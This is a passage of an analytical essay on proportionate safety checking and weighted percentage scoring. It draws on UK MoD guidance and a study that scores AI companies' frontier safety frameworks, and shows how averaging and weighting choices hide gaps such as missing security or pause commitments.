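The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 9* (2026), updated on 1 September, covers that kind of checking, though for safety management in general rather than safety cases. It recommends that checking be "proportionate to the consequences of failure". Its examples include real-time monitoring of key controls, with clear steps to take when a measurement is out of range. For the shuttle, proportionate checking would mean working on L1 before the logs. The guidance also warns that ineffective data may obscure key information, and says organisations need not report everything they can measure.

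Two other parts of the guidance would suit a coverage report. First, organisations should record their first baseline as the benchmark for later changes, and a major change may require a new one. Similarly, a restructured argument needs its score recalculated on the old version. Second, performance on each expectation is graded separately as unsatisfactory, limited, moderate or substantial. The framework for Element 9 shows no average across its four expectations, so a weak grade stays visible.

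The grades can still reward an organisation for having a process. An organisation needs standardised leading, lagging and cultural indicators to reach "moderate" for measuring performance. To reach "substantial", it must also review them regularly and share them across defence. It could meet all these requirements with indicators that rarely detect a failure.

### Weighted percentages for AI safety frameworks

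A current example of weighted percentage scoring comes from AI governance. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve AI companies published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying, assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from their most capable models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored all twelve in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (first published December 2025, revised 2026). They work at SaferAI and disclose that it helped write one of the frameworks, G42's.

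They are scoring written commitments, which is a different task from counting monitored assumptions, but the arithmetic is similar. They divide risk management into four dimensions worth 25% each: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. These branch into 65 weighted criteria. Each criterion gets one of seven grades:

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0% | Not mentioned |
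| 10% | Barely acknowledged |
| 25% | Partially addressed, with few details |
| 50% | Moderately addressed, with important gaps |
| 75% | Well addressed, with minor gaps |
| 90% | Excellent and comprehensive |
| 100% | The highest possible standard |

The total is a weighted average. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI second with 33% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would get 54%.

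Stelling and colleagues took the criteria from a risk management framework based on industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The weights have a weaker basis because they reflect the researchers' own assessment of how important each criterion is. Many of the weights are equal, including those for the four dimensions and for the criteria within each part of governance. Graydon and Holloway criticised equal weights in similar schemes.

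The published scores allow a rough test of how much the weights matter. Anthropic scored 49% on governance and OpenAI 35%, but OpenAI did better on average across the other three dimensions. If governance counted for less than about 19% instead of 25%, with the rest divided equally among the other three, OpenAI would come first. Other results are more stable. Anthropic beat third-placed G42 on all four dimensions, so no reweighting could reverse their order.

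Averaging does hide serious gaps. Elon Musk's company xAI and the chip maker NVIDIA both scored 16% overall:

| Criterion or group of criteria | Points out of 100 | xAI | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security against theft of the model | 4.4 | 0% | 30% |
| Policy to halt development if safeguards fall short | 3.25 | 50% | 25% |
| Modelling how risks could lead to harm | 10 | 31% | 14% |
| Named owner for each key risk | 1.6 | 25% | 50% |
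| Staff can safely report problems | 0.8 | 75% | 10% |
| **Total for all criteria** | **100** | **16%** | **16%** |

xAI's framework gives no detail on its security measures. That could be a fatal gap, because a thief who copies a model can run it without the developer's safeguards, yet it costs xAI at most 4.4 points. The company may have good security that it doesn't describe, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a framework can differ from actual practice in either direction. They also acknowledge that they assess whether a commitment exists and not whether it is any good. A company could score well for setting a danger threshold that is far too high, just as count coverage gives credit for a metric that never raises an alarm.

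If a company's process for outside verification of its security scores higher than its own measures and proof combined, one scoring rule uses the higher score instead of an average. This is reasonable when either route would be enough, but it can only raise a score. A company can't score above 50% on the proof criterion unless it justifies its security measures in advance. The total, which is the average of the four dimensions, has no such limit.

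Losing one important commitment can barely change a percentage score. Anthropic earned half marks, or about 1.6 points, for its policy on halting development. Without those points, its total would fall from 34% to roughly 33%, about level with OpenAI. Anthropic did replace the policy that Stelling and colleagues had scored, on 24 February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic justified the change mainly by arguing that the level of risk depends on what all leading developers do. Stelling and colleagues note in their 2026 revision that the new version removed the unilateral pause commitments, but they had finished scoring by then.

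Other assessors give that commitment much more weight than a point or two. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists restoring it first among its recommendations to Anthropic. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) used an expert panel and converted letter grades to numbers from 0 to 4.3. It therefore also reduces many judgements to one score, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform.

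The 34% refers to version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which had reached version 3.3 by 26 May (Anthropic, 2026). Anyone who quotes the percentage without the version presents a policy that no longer applies as if it were current.

Stelling and colleagues do much of what a good coverage report should do. They publish each score with quotations and reasons, name the companies that scored zero on security, and list the changes that weakened a framework. But their headline percentage has no minimum requirements. If they withheld a total from any company with a zero for security or for its policy on halting development, xAI, Cohere and the South Korean company Naver would have no percentage to quote until they raised those scores.
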